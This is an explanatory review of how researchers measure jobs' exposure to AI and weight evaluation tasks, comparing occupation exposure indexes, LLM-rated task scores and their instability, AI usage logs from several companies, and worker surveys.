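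The index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans comes closest to using benchmark results. Its 2018 version started from measured progress in AI applications such as image recognition and translation, and used human abilities to connect them to jobs. For the 2021 version, crowd workers rated how closely each application relates to each ability in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or manual dexterity. If $x_{aj}$ is the rated link between application $a$ and ability $j$, the ability's exposure is $A_j = \sum_a x_{aj}$, and the score of occupation $o$ is

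$$\frac{\sum_j L_{jo}\, I_{jo}\, A_j}{\sum_j L_{jo}\, I_{jo}}$$

where $L_{jo}$ and $I_{jo}$ are O\*NET's ratings of the level and importance of that ability in the occupation. Every application counts equally in the 2021 version, so a better test result in translation leaves the scores unchanged. Tasks and hours do not appear at all. The researchers then standardised the scores of 774 occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). The index can therefore rank occupations, but it cannot show what share of anyone's work AI could do.

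Felten, Raj and Seamans published a version for generative AI in 2023, but most later research has followed a design from OpenAI that came out the same year.

### The 2023 ratings

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether access to a language model would let a worker finish a task in half the time or less, at the same quality. Raters gave each task one of three main labels:

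- *E0*: the model would not halve the time, or quality would fall.
- *E1*: a chatbot alone would halve the time.
- *E2*: a chatbot alone would not halve the time, but extra software built on the model could.

A fourth label, E3, covers tasks that need image capabilities, and the analysis treats it as E2. An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. E2 tasks score only half because the extra software they need would require further investment. The researchers also report a lower bound that counts only E1 tasks and an upper bound that counts E2 tasks in full.

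Researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI rated O\*NET's detailed work activities and some of its tasks, while GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same label about 66 per cent of the time. The human raters had little experience of most of the occupations and usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, although the same activity can involve very different work in different occupations. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to gambling cage workers, who hand over cash in person, and to online merchants.

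About 15 per cent of tasks were rated E1. Adding E2 raised the share to between 47 and 56 per cent. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, contrary to earlier ratings of exposure to machine learning in general.

The human ratings also allow a rough check on how much employment weights matter. Counting only E1, 2.3 per cent of occupations had at least half of their tasks exposed, and about 3 per cent of workers were in those occupations. With E2 counted in full, the figures were 47.3 per cent of occupations and 49 per cent of workers. Counting workers instead of occupations changed the result by less than two percentage points, while counting E2 in full raised it by about 45. Employment weights made little difference because an occupation's exposure was almost unrelated to its size.

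Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 scores as a central input to the debate on the future of work, but warn that the scores' limitations have grown as people apply them to times and places further from those of the original ratings. The International Labour Organization has extended the approach to other countries. Official statisticians have also taken up exposure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

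### From task ratings to an occupation's score

When Eloundou and colleagues averaged the task ratings within each occupation, they gave O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They noted that ignoring how important each task is leads to some curious results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. The table shows how this can happen, using invented figures for a simplified version of a barber's job.

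| Task | Rating | O\*NET type | Importance (1 to 5) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and style hair | 0 | Core | 5 | 70% |
| Clean tools and chairs | 0 | Core | 4 | 12% |
| Book appointments | 1 | Core | 4 | 6% |
| Keep client records | 0.5 | Supplemental | 3 | 5% |
| Order supplies | 0.5 | Supplemental | 3 | 4% |
| Write advertisements | 1 | Supplemental | 2 | 3% |

With equal weights the barber scores $3/6 = 0.50$. Doubling the weight of core tasks gives $4/9$, or 0.44, and weighting by importance gives $9/21$, or 0.43. Weighting by time gives

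$$0.06 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.03 \times 1 = 0.135$$

Half of the barber's work counts as exposed under the first method, and about a seventh under the last. Weighting tasks by importance corrects little of the difference because the top importance rating is only five times the bottom one, while this barber spends 23 times as long cutting hair as writing advertisements. When Eloundou and colleagues tried importance weights, their findings did not change significantly. This result is weak evidence about time weights, which can differ far more between tasks.

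Barbers may be an extreme case, since many office workers spend most of their time on tasks with similar ratings. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that Anthropic's usage-based measure of exposure, which weights tasks by time, was also insensitive to task weights. However, the times are Claude's estimates. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) instead uses time shares estimated from workers' answers to O\*NET about how relevant and how frequent each task is. The answers come from people who do the job, but the time shares are still rough because O\*NET does not record hours.

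Researchers apply a second set of weights when they combine occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) averages the 2023 scores within about 22 broad groups, counting every occupation in a group equally. The averages range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computing and mathematics. Equal weighting keeps the measure fixed when people change jobs, which helps in a study of employment over time. But an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with a million, so the average does not describe the typical worker in the group.

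### How much depends on the rater

The weights can only be as useful as the ratings they multiply. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical task descriptions to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the highest and lowest, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57 per cent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the range as 14 to 51 per cent of the average job's tasks. The share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3 to 51 per cent. (IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion article by Yin, gives 14 to 51 per cent as the share of highly exposed occupations, but the factor of 3.6 in the working paper refers to average exposure.)

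GPT-4 rated economists' work 10 per cent exposed to AI, GPT-5 just over 50 per cent and Claude 80 per cent, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. Newer models may give higher ratings partly because they have more information about what AI can now do, though Gemini gave the lowest ratings of the three newer models. Some of the disagreement seems to be about what the question means. Claude rated supervising staff as highly exposed in jobs from chief executive to factory supervisor, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low.

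These differences also affect research on employment. When Yin and colleagues related exposure to county employment, one model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative effect and another's gave a statistically insignificant positive effect. The working paper's positive estimate is not evidence of job gains, although Yin's opinion article describes the result as a reversal from job losses to job gains. The disagreement still undermines a conclusion that rests on one model's ratings. In estimates for individual workers, the size of the effect varied 2.4-fold.

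Rankings of jobs may be more stable than levels of exposure. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups (1,100 combinations). They lowered the threshold from a 50 to a 25 per cent time saving and asked each model for the probability of each of the four labels instead of a single choice. They then weighted each activity by how important individual workers said it was in their own job, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores.

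The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on which model rated them, even though the correlations between the models' rankings of jobs were between 0.74 and 0.92. A model that rates every job slightly lower can move a large group of them from 0.52 to 0.48, below the cutoff, without changing their order. Rerunning the same model barely changed the ranking, but switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching to another company's model.

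Yin, by contrast, told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate". *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) is closer to Henseke and colleagues. Its index rates O\*NET tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. Three models' task ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. These results suggest that a rubric which asks for finer judgements can produce steadier rankings. They do not refute Yin and colleagues, because the rubrics differ and Yin and colleagues' models had to choose a single label for each task under the 2023 rules.

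Models can agree on a ranking and still be wrong, because they may all share a bias. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, finds that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely capture how cognitive an occupation's work is. Webb's patent measure does not show this problem, but nobody has established that it measures exposure well. If Rai is right, two models could agree closely mainly because both can tell office work from manual work. Their ratings would then help little in choosing between mathematics and spreadsheets for a test of AI, since both are cognitive.

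### The 2026 re-rating of all O\*NET tasks

Models might rate tasks better if given evidence. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (May 2026) reported that more than 20 per cent of a model's labels changed when they altered only the temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. When they supplied news and research about AI with each task, fewer than 1.6 per cent changed.

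Their larger study in November, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, covers all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. For each pair, a search program selects up to five relevant passages from about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts. Seven open-weight models receive these passages and six facts about the occupation's working conditions, such as how often workers meet face to face. Each model splits the task into two to five steps and labels the whole task by the steps that take the most time. Time therefore affects the result twice, first in labeling the task and then in weighting it by its share of the job. The rubric describes a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use ordinary office software, so some work that needed extra software in 2023 now counts as E1.

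Most of the seven models gave the E1 label more often than GPT-4 had in 2023. All seven gave E2 and E3, the labels that credit software that does not yet exist, much less often. They put between 12 and 24 per cent of tasks in E2 or E3, while GPT-4 had put 41 per cent there. The number of exposed workers therefore depends on how much an E2 task counts. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

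| Score for an E2 or E3 task | 2023 ratings | Re-rating, without usage data | Re-rating, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can determine the right score for E2. The right score depends on the purpose. A forecast for next year should give little credit to software that nobody has built, while a forecast for the next decade should give more.

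The last column weights the seven models so that their combined ratings fit a record of what people use Claude for. Claude's users do a lot of office work, so the fit lowers exposure by the largest percentage in low-paid occupations. It also gives half of the total weight to the model with the lowest ratings, because most tasks in the record have no recorded use. The version without usage data better measures what AI could do.

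Ratings for some occupations changed substantially. In the fitted version, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. These changes combine the effects of new models, a new rubric and a new prompt, so they do not measure how far AI advanced between 2023 and 2026.

The benefit of the added evidence is also less clear than it seemed in May. In the earlier paper, human and machine judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 70 per cent of disagreements. In the November study, Mouchel and colleagues do not use their own comparisons of this kind as evidence, because they had selected the items. They find that the passages, facts and instructions mainly lowered the overall level of exposure, from 69.0 to 39.0 million workers in the version without usage data, and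 did not clearly improve the ranking of tasks. They added and removed all three together, so the passages may have contributed little. News coverage of manual work is also thinner, so a low score there may only mean that journalists have not written about it.

### Reach without reliability, cost or adoption

Exposure ratings are most useful as a rough upper limit on where AI could be used. Demirer and colleagues found that 93 per cent of occupations had at least one exposed task, while 64 per cent had at least one that people were observed using Claude for. Anthropic (2026) reports that Eloundou and colleagues had scored 97 per cent of the tasks observed in its usage data at 0.5 or 1. The 2023 ratings therefore missed very little of what people later did with Claude, but they also included many tasks that never appeared in the data, such as authorising drug refills, which scored 1. Anthropic's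 possible reasons for such gaps include legal limits, human checks and the need for particular software.

The limit applies only to the question in the rubric, which is whether AI can at least halve the time a task takes. The re-rating without usage data classed 12 per cent of the tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed, often because AI helped with the paperwork in a task that was mostly other work. People also use AI when it saves less than half of the time, and those savings can add up. If AI saves 45 per cent of the time on a task that fills 80 per cent of the working day, the worker saves 36 per cent of the day, but the task scores 0. If AI halves the time on a task that fills a tenth of the day, the worker saves 5 per cent of the day, and the task scores 1. An evaluator who used exposure scores to estimate savings would rank these two tasks in the wrong order.

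Reliability is missing from the ratings because the rubric asks about time saved "at equivalent quality". A rater has to imagine whether the AI's work would be good enough, and nobody counts its errors. Two tasks can both score 1 even if an AI fails at the first once in a thousand attempts and at the second once in ten. The ratings also omit the price of running the AI and of checking its work, as well as any decision by an employer to adopt it. (How well they predict adoption is a question for surveys of workers, and how well they track jobs is one for employment data.)

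An evaluator can still use exposure ratings to choose which common tasks to test. For example, bookkeeping tasks with high ratings and large shares of working time would be good candidates. The tests would replace opinions with measured success rates, which the evaluator could then combine using the same workforce weights.

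## Records of what people ask AI to do

Companies that run AI models have a record of every request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each analysed these usage logs and published the shares of different tasks, which evaluators can use as weights. The shares vary widely between studies, partly because the companies have different users and partly because the studies count different things.

### From a conversation to a task weight

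*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of usage logs from 13 to 20 November 2025. The sample contains one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, and one million records from Anthropic's API, which software uses to send requests to Claude. Each API record holds one request and one answer, which may come from the middle of a longer exchange.

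Usage in a single week may not be typical, and for its June 2026 report Anthropic instead sampled conversations every day. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

A language model then reads and labels the conversations, and the researchers publish only totals. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out categories with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 user accounts. A task that comes up ten times in a million conversations therefore has a published weight of zero. For its comparison of countries, Anthropic also excluded conversations it had flagged as possible safety violations. These rules hardly change the weight of email drafting, but they can remove the rare, dangerous requests that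 matter when weighting tasks by their stakes.

The labels usually come from O\*NET, but *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that the companies use different levels of it. Anthropic assigns each conversation to one of O\*NET's thousands of tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI use its 332 intermediate activities. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose the shorter list for *Working with AI*, their study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, because a single intermediate activity covers all programming, whereas more than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks. A person who asks for help with a broken script may be a web developer or a data scientist, and the researchers usually cannot tell which. Anthropic's labels look more precise, but choosing between near-identical tasks involves some guesswork.

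Models also mislabel conversations. Tomlinson and colleagues checked their model's answers against those of three people who had not seen them. Appel and colleagues compared their newest measures with a researcher's judgement on a small set of conversations, and say the measures point in the right direction but are not exact.

The last step is to calculate each task's share of the conversations. When a conversation involves three activities, Tomlinson and colleagues count a third of it toward each, whereas Anthropic assigns the whole conversation to one task.

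### A few tasks dominate, but not the same ones everywhere

Appel and colleagues found more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24 per cent of conversations. On the API, the top ten made up 32 per cent of records. The most common task on both was modifying software to correct errors, accounting for 6 per cent of Claude.ai conversations and about 10 per cent of API records. Weighting by frequency on Claude.ai would give this task about 4,000 times the weight of a task that just met the minimum for publication.

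The two services otherwise differ a good deal:

| November 2025 | Claude.ai | Claude API |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Education tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and media tasks | 11% | 6% |
| Use for work | 46% | 74% |
| User hands over the task with little discussion | 32% | 64% |
| Average time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
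| Success rate, as judged by Claude | 67% | 49% |

(Another chapter of the same report gives 34 and 46 per cent for computing and mathematics.) Businesses use the API for work that software can send to Claude in bulk, such as sorting emails, processing invoices and writing sales messages. Claude.ai users bring more homework, creative writing and personal questions, and they can correct Claude when it makes a mistake.

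The mix of tasks also changes within months. Anthropic (2026) reports that the top ten tasks had fallen to 19 per cent of Claude.ai conversations by February 2026. Coding was moving to the API, and new users were asking about sports results and home maintenance. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. An evaluator using the November weights in February would have given coursework more than one and a half times its actual share.

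Coding has a much smaller share of ChatGPT use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied ChatGPT's consumer accounts up to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. The study draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. David Deming, one of its authors, gives the shares of messages in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*:

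- *Practical guidance*: 28.3 per cent, including 10.2 per cent for tutoring and teaching.
- *Writing*: 28.1 per cent, including 10.6 per cent for editing or criticising text that the user supplies.
- *Seeking information*: 21.3 per cent, mostly facts that people might otherwise look up with a search engine.
- *Computer programming*: 4.2 per cent.

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later, as non-work messages grew eightfold and work messages grew 3.4-fold. Deming attributes more than two thirds of the non-work growth to people who already had accounts, so usage weights can change a lot even if the users stay the same. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that writing fell from over a third of messages to 24 per cent in about a year, while information seeking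 rose from 14 to 24 per cent. The study is now well over a year old, and its shares may be far from current ones if usage has kept changing at that pace.

Products from the same company can differ as much as products from different companies. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, which employers buy for their staff. Nearly half of its active users did some "technical digital work" in a given week, and more than half did documentation or technical writing. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covered about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft's paid office assistant, which is also used almost entirely for work. It found that writing was the main use, followed by activities such as finding information, analysis and making decisions.

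### Whose work is it?

A label such as "correct errors in software" describes a request but doesn't identify the sender's job, and people often ask for help with work that O\*NET assigns to other occupations. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, measured how often this happens in more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users who had stated their role when they signed up for a business account. The users belonged to eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

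A model matched each message to one O\*NET activity. The researchers called an activity generic if it resembled the work of most of the groups, as writing emails does. They counted the rest as the user's own work if O\*NET linked the activity to the user's occupation, or if its description was close enough in meaning to one that O\*NET did link. Everything else belonged to another occupation. Of all the messages, 61.5 per cent were generic, 21.8 per cent concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8 per cent concerned another. Leaving out the generic messages, the share for other occupations is

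$$\frac{16.8}{16.8 + 21.8} = 43.5\%$$

The figure ranged from 28 to 77 per cent across the groups and was highest for customer experience. Typical cases are a salesperson exploring a customer dataset without waiting for an analyst, or a marketer fixing a web page.

The 43.5 per cent depends on what counts as generic and on how close in meaning two activities must be, and a stricter rule for closeness would probably raise it. Chin and Richmond also cannot tell whether these users did such work before they had AI, or whether anyone used the results. Even so, the finding is a problem for workforce weighting. O\*NET describes how occupations have divided work up to now. If salespeople take over some data analysis, the number of analysts no longer shows how many people do that task. (Workers' own accounts of their AI use differ from the logs too, which is a matter for surveys.)

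Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the user and the AI may be doing different work in the same conversation. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use it. The researchers labelled goals and actions separately in about 200,000 US Copilot conversations from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and half had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. In 40 per cent of conversations, the goal and the action had no activity in common. Users most often wanted to gather information, write or communicate, while the AI mostly provided information, wrote, taught and advised.

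The right label depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. User goals show whose work AI is helping with, while AI actions show whose work it might replace, which in the printer example is the help desk's. A capability test should also follow the AI's action, since the model has to explain a printer clearly.

### Adding success rates to the count

People may often ask an AI to do a task that it does badly. In January 2026 Anthropic therefore added five "primitives", basic measures that Claude estimates for each conversation. They cover the complexity of the task (including how long a person would need for it), the skills of the user and the AI, the purpose (work, coursework or personal), how many decisions the user leaves to the AI, and whether the AI succeeded.

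Appel and colleagues use the success rates to estimate how much of an occupation's working day Claude could handle, which they call effective AI coverage. It can be written as

$$C_o = \sum_t h_{ot}\, p_t$$

where $h_{ot}$ is the share of working time that task $t$ takes in occupation $o$ and $p_t$ is Claude's success rate on it, with zero for a task that does not appear in the usage data. Importance here means time, not O\*NET's importance rating. Claude estimates how many hours a task takes, and workers' answers to O\*NET supply how often they do it.

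Suppose a clerk has nine tasks and people bring two of them to Claude. One takes 60 per cent of the clerk's time, and Claude succeeds at it 80 per cent of the time. The other takes 5 per cent, with a success rate of 60 per cent. A simple count gives a coverage of two ninths, or 22 per cent, while effective coverage is $0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.51$, or 51 per cent. Data entry workers are a real example. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the Claude data, but one of these, reading and entering data from documents, takes the most time. The reverse is true of microbiologists, since half of their tasks appear but the laboratory work that takes most of their time does not.

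Effective coverage is a better measure than a count of tasks, but it assumes that Claude would do as well on the rest of a task as on the parts people chose to give it. Some matches between AI use and job tasks also have little effect on the job. For example, Claude can help a teacher prepare a lecture without shortening the time the teacher spends giving it.

Tomlinson and colleagues' "AI applicability score" uses similar ingredients:

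$$a_o = \sum_j w_{oj}\,\mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j$$

The weight $w_{oj}$ is activity $j$'s share of the occupation's work, based on O\*NET's importance and relevance ratings. The term in brackets equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 per cent of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. The term $c_j$ is the rate at which the AI completes the user's task, and $s_j$ is the proportion of conversations in which the AI could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. The researchers calculate the score once for user goals and once for AI actions, and average the two. Usage affects the score only through the 0.05 per cent threshold, so an activity with 5 per cent of conversations gets no more credit for its popularity than one that just meets it.

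Mathematicians and customer service representatives have similar scores, 0.39 and 0.44. Copilot users ask for help with more of the mathematicians' activities (91 against 72 per cent, by weight), but the AI completes a smaller share of these requests (74 against 90 per cent). Multiplying each score by employment gives customer service well over a thousand times the weight, because the United States has about 2.9 million customer service representatives and about 2,200 mathematicians.

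The scores agree fairly well with the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.73 across occupations. But passenger attendants rank third, largely because both they and chatbots provide information to people. A chatbot may be just as useful for explaining a delayed connection, but it cannot help a passenger down the steps. The success rates also come from 2024 models, so they will understate what current models can do.

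Tomlinson and colleagues warn against using logs to state what share of workers AI affects, because the result depends on the minimum share of conversations an activity must reach to be counted. Almost no workers have half of their work covered when the minimum is 1 per cent, but almost all do when it is 0.01 per cent. The ranking of occupations by AI's effect barely changes with the minimum. Appel and colleagues had the same problem estimating AI's effect on US productivity. Their estimate is 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade if they include only tasks that appear at least 200 times in their sample, and about 5 points if they include every task that appears at least 15 times. Allowing for failures lowers the 1.8-point estimate to 1.2 points with Claude.ai data and 1.0 with API data.

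### Success falls as tasks get longer

Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. In the API data, its success rate fell from around 60 per cent on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45 per cent on tasks of five hours or more. A line fitted through the results crosses 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the line reaches 50 per cent only when extrapolated to about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation lets users break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way.

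METR's tests gave a 50 per cent point of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the sample week. The API figure lies between them, but METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, which would raise the success rate in the logs. A better model might not improve the line, because people might bring it harder versions of the same task.

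Claude also estimated the length of the tasks and its own success. If it judges long tasks more harshly than short ones, the decline in success with task length will look steeper than it is. Newer models can do much longer tasks, so the figures of 3.5 and 19 hours are out of date. The decline itself is more credible than its size, since METR finds the same decline on tasks with known outcomes.

A count of requests gives a ten-minute task the same weight as a ten-hour task. Suppose 90 people bring half-hour tasks, which the AI completes 60 per cent of the time, and ten bring six-hour tasks, which it completes 45 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 58.5 per cent per request, but 51.4 per cent when weighted by the 105 hours of human work that the requests represent.

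### Conversations, messages, tokens, minutes or users

Researchers have to choose what unit to count, and the choice affects the results. Deming explains that some people keep a single ChatGPT conversation going indefinitely and jump between topics, so one label for the whole conversation would be misleading. But a single message may be only "make it shorter", which doesn't show what the task is. OpenAI's researchers compromised by having a model label each message, giving the model up to ten earlier messages as context.

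An invented log of one week shows how much the choice can matter. It contains three kinds of task: writing short emails, tutoring over many messages, and building apps. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly tracks the computing involved. Each cell gives the count, with the resulting weight in brackets. The last column assumes that the AI succeeds at 95 per cent of emails, 80 per cent of tutoring and 50 per cent of apps.

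| Unit | Emails | Tutoring | Apps | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of each task | 80 (67%) | 30 (25%) | 10 (8%) | 0.88 |
| Conversations | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) | 0.86 |
| Messages | 240 (20%) | 600 (50%) | 360 (30%) | 0.74 |
| Minutes spent by users | 360 (15%) | 1,440 (60%) | 600 (25%) | 0.75 |
| Thousands of tokens | 120 (2%) | 480 (8%) | 5,400 (90%) | 0.53 |

The same AI in the same week can score 0.88 or 0.53, depending on the unit used to count tasks. Emails are the largest task when counting users or conversations, tutoring is the largest when counting messages or minutes, and apps are the largest when counting tokens.

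Real logs show the same effects. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that many ChatGPT Enterprise users turned to it for legal, financial and research tasks, but that these tasks made up a small share of messages. Industries also looked more alike when the researchers counted messages than when they counted users. Counting messages gives more weight to people who send more, such as early-career workers, who sent eight or nine more a week than the average active user in their firm.

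Weighting tasks by tokens instead of conversations gives more weight to well-paid work. In Anthropic's June data, a typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one about tasks from the worst-paid third. Conversations about building apps used more than three times the median number of tokens, while explanations used about a fifth of the median. But tokens are an unreliable guide to value. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

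The number of recorded tasks can change with the software people use, even if the work stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits a job into many small API requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. One afternoon of programming can therefore add dozens of records across several categories. Anthropic says this is why the top ten tasks' share of API use stayed roughly flat while coding grew.

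Figures from different platforms may not be comparable, because they count different things. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sets several side by side, including conversations on Claude.ai, tokens on OpenRouter (a service offering many companies' models), queries to Perplexity's Comet agent and downloads of agent tools. Roleplay makes up 17 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens, but its share of requests could be much smaller if roleplay sessions are long.

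In November 2026, Anthropic released a study of scientists who use Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of their Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of their Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic estimated that it took 27.6 per cent of their working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. A test for scientists would therefore give data analysis more weight if it were weighted by usage than if it were weighted by working time.

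The human working time that the AI's output replaces is probably the most useful unit for predicting economic disruption, because employers pay for hours. No log records this time directly, and Claude's estimates of it are the nearest substitute. Attempts are a better unit for predicting harm from ordinary errors, because each one can go wrong, and a wrong answer to a short question about a drug dose can do as much damage as a wrong answer to a long one. Tokens are useful mainly for predicting the cost of running the AI.

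### ChatGPT weights and Claude API weights compared

Suppose an evaluator builds two tests of 1,000 questions each. One divides its questions among tasks according to each task's share of consumer ChatGPT messages up to July 2025, and the other uses each task's share of Claude API records in November 2025.

| Test weighted by ChatGPT use | Questions | Test weighted by Claude API use | Questions |
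|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 283 | Computing and mathematics | 520 |
| Writing | 281 | Office and administration | 150 |
| Seeking information | 213 | Arts, design and media | 60 |
| Programming | 42 | Education | 40 |
| Everything else | 181 | Everything else | 230 |

The categories do not match exactly, because OpenAI sorted messages by topic and Anthropic sorted them by the occupation that usually does the task. A request to edit an advertisement is writing in OpenAI's scheme but might fall under sales or media in Anthropic's. The difference in programming is too large for this mismatch to explain. An improvement of ten percentage points in programming would raise the ChatGPT-weighted score by 0.4 points, and would raise the API-weighted score by up to 5.2 points if the whole computing category improved equally. A model that improved at tutoring and health advice would gain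 much more on the ChatGPT-weighted score.

The gap is smaller when personal use is left out, but it remains. Among work-related ChatGPT messages, Deming puts writing at about 40 per cent and technical help, which includes programming, at 10 per cent. The two companies' users look more alike when the categories are broad enough. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* grouped Claude use and ChatGPT's work use into O\*NET's 41 general activities and found important similarities, though finding information and making decisions ranked higher for ChatGPT, and teaching and advising ranked higher for Claude. But broad categories are of limited use for choosing test questions, since "working with computers" could involve a spreadsheet or an operating system.

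The API weights have an advantage for forecasting changes in jobs because most API use is for work and most is automated. Anthropic expects tasks that move from Claude.ai to the API to be an early sign of change in the jobs concerned. But its API customers are companies that have already built software around Claude, and many of them write code for a living, so their requests are a poor sample of what employers in general pay people to do. Researchers can reweight platform data to match the workforce, as *Who Uses AI?* (2026) does. The ChatGPT weights are better for studying everyday errors because many students and people with health questions use ChatGPT.

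Neither set of usage records gives much support to a test made up of olympiad problems. Anthropic's computing and mathematics category consists mostly of coding, and the ChatGPT categories fit homework better than research. Usage weights would change if researchers began sending AI many open problems. Weights based on tokens would change sooner than weights based on users, because a few people can run an AI on one proof for days.

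## Surveys of workers

A usage log covers only one AI company's customers. It omits workers who never use a chatbot and captures only part of the AI use of those who use several companies' chatbots. In a representative survey, researchers question a sample that resembles the whole workforce, including people who don't use AI, and can ask about use on every platform. They can therefore estimate an adoption rate, the share of the people doing a task who use AI for it.

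AI users differ greatly from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* reports that tasks from computing and mathematics jobs supply about half of Claude's API records, but those jobs make up 3.4 per cent of US employment. Food preparation jobs make up 8.8 per cent of employment, but their tasks account for 0.7 per cent of Claude conversations.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) produced the first nationally representative adoption rates for detailed tasks. They used their Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64. It copies many questions from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey of employment, so the researchers can check their results against official figures.

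O\*NET's roughly 2,000 detailed activities are too many to list in a questionnaire, so Bick and colleagues first ask for a person's occupation, then show the ten activities that O\*NET rates as most important in it. Respondents tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI for their job then tick the activities for which they use it regularly. The study pools nearly 14,000 workers from four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026.

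The answers give two indexes. The occupation-level index is the share of an occupation's workers who use AI for their job, and the task-level index is the share of workers doing a task who regularly use AI for that task. A lawyer who uses AI only to look up precedents counts as an AI user in the occupation-level index, but counts as a user only for legal research in the task-level index.

By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33 per cent in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's study summary *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Rates ranged from 87 per cent among computer and information research scientists to 5 per cent among animal caretakers. The tasks with the highest rates were reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, at 61 per cent each. No respondent reported using AI to drive trucks or collect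 specimens from patients.

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The table counts larger occupations and more common tasks for more.

| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Over 80% | Over 40% |
| Above 50% | 40% | Under 3% |
| Above 70% | About 16% | None |

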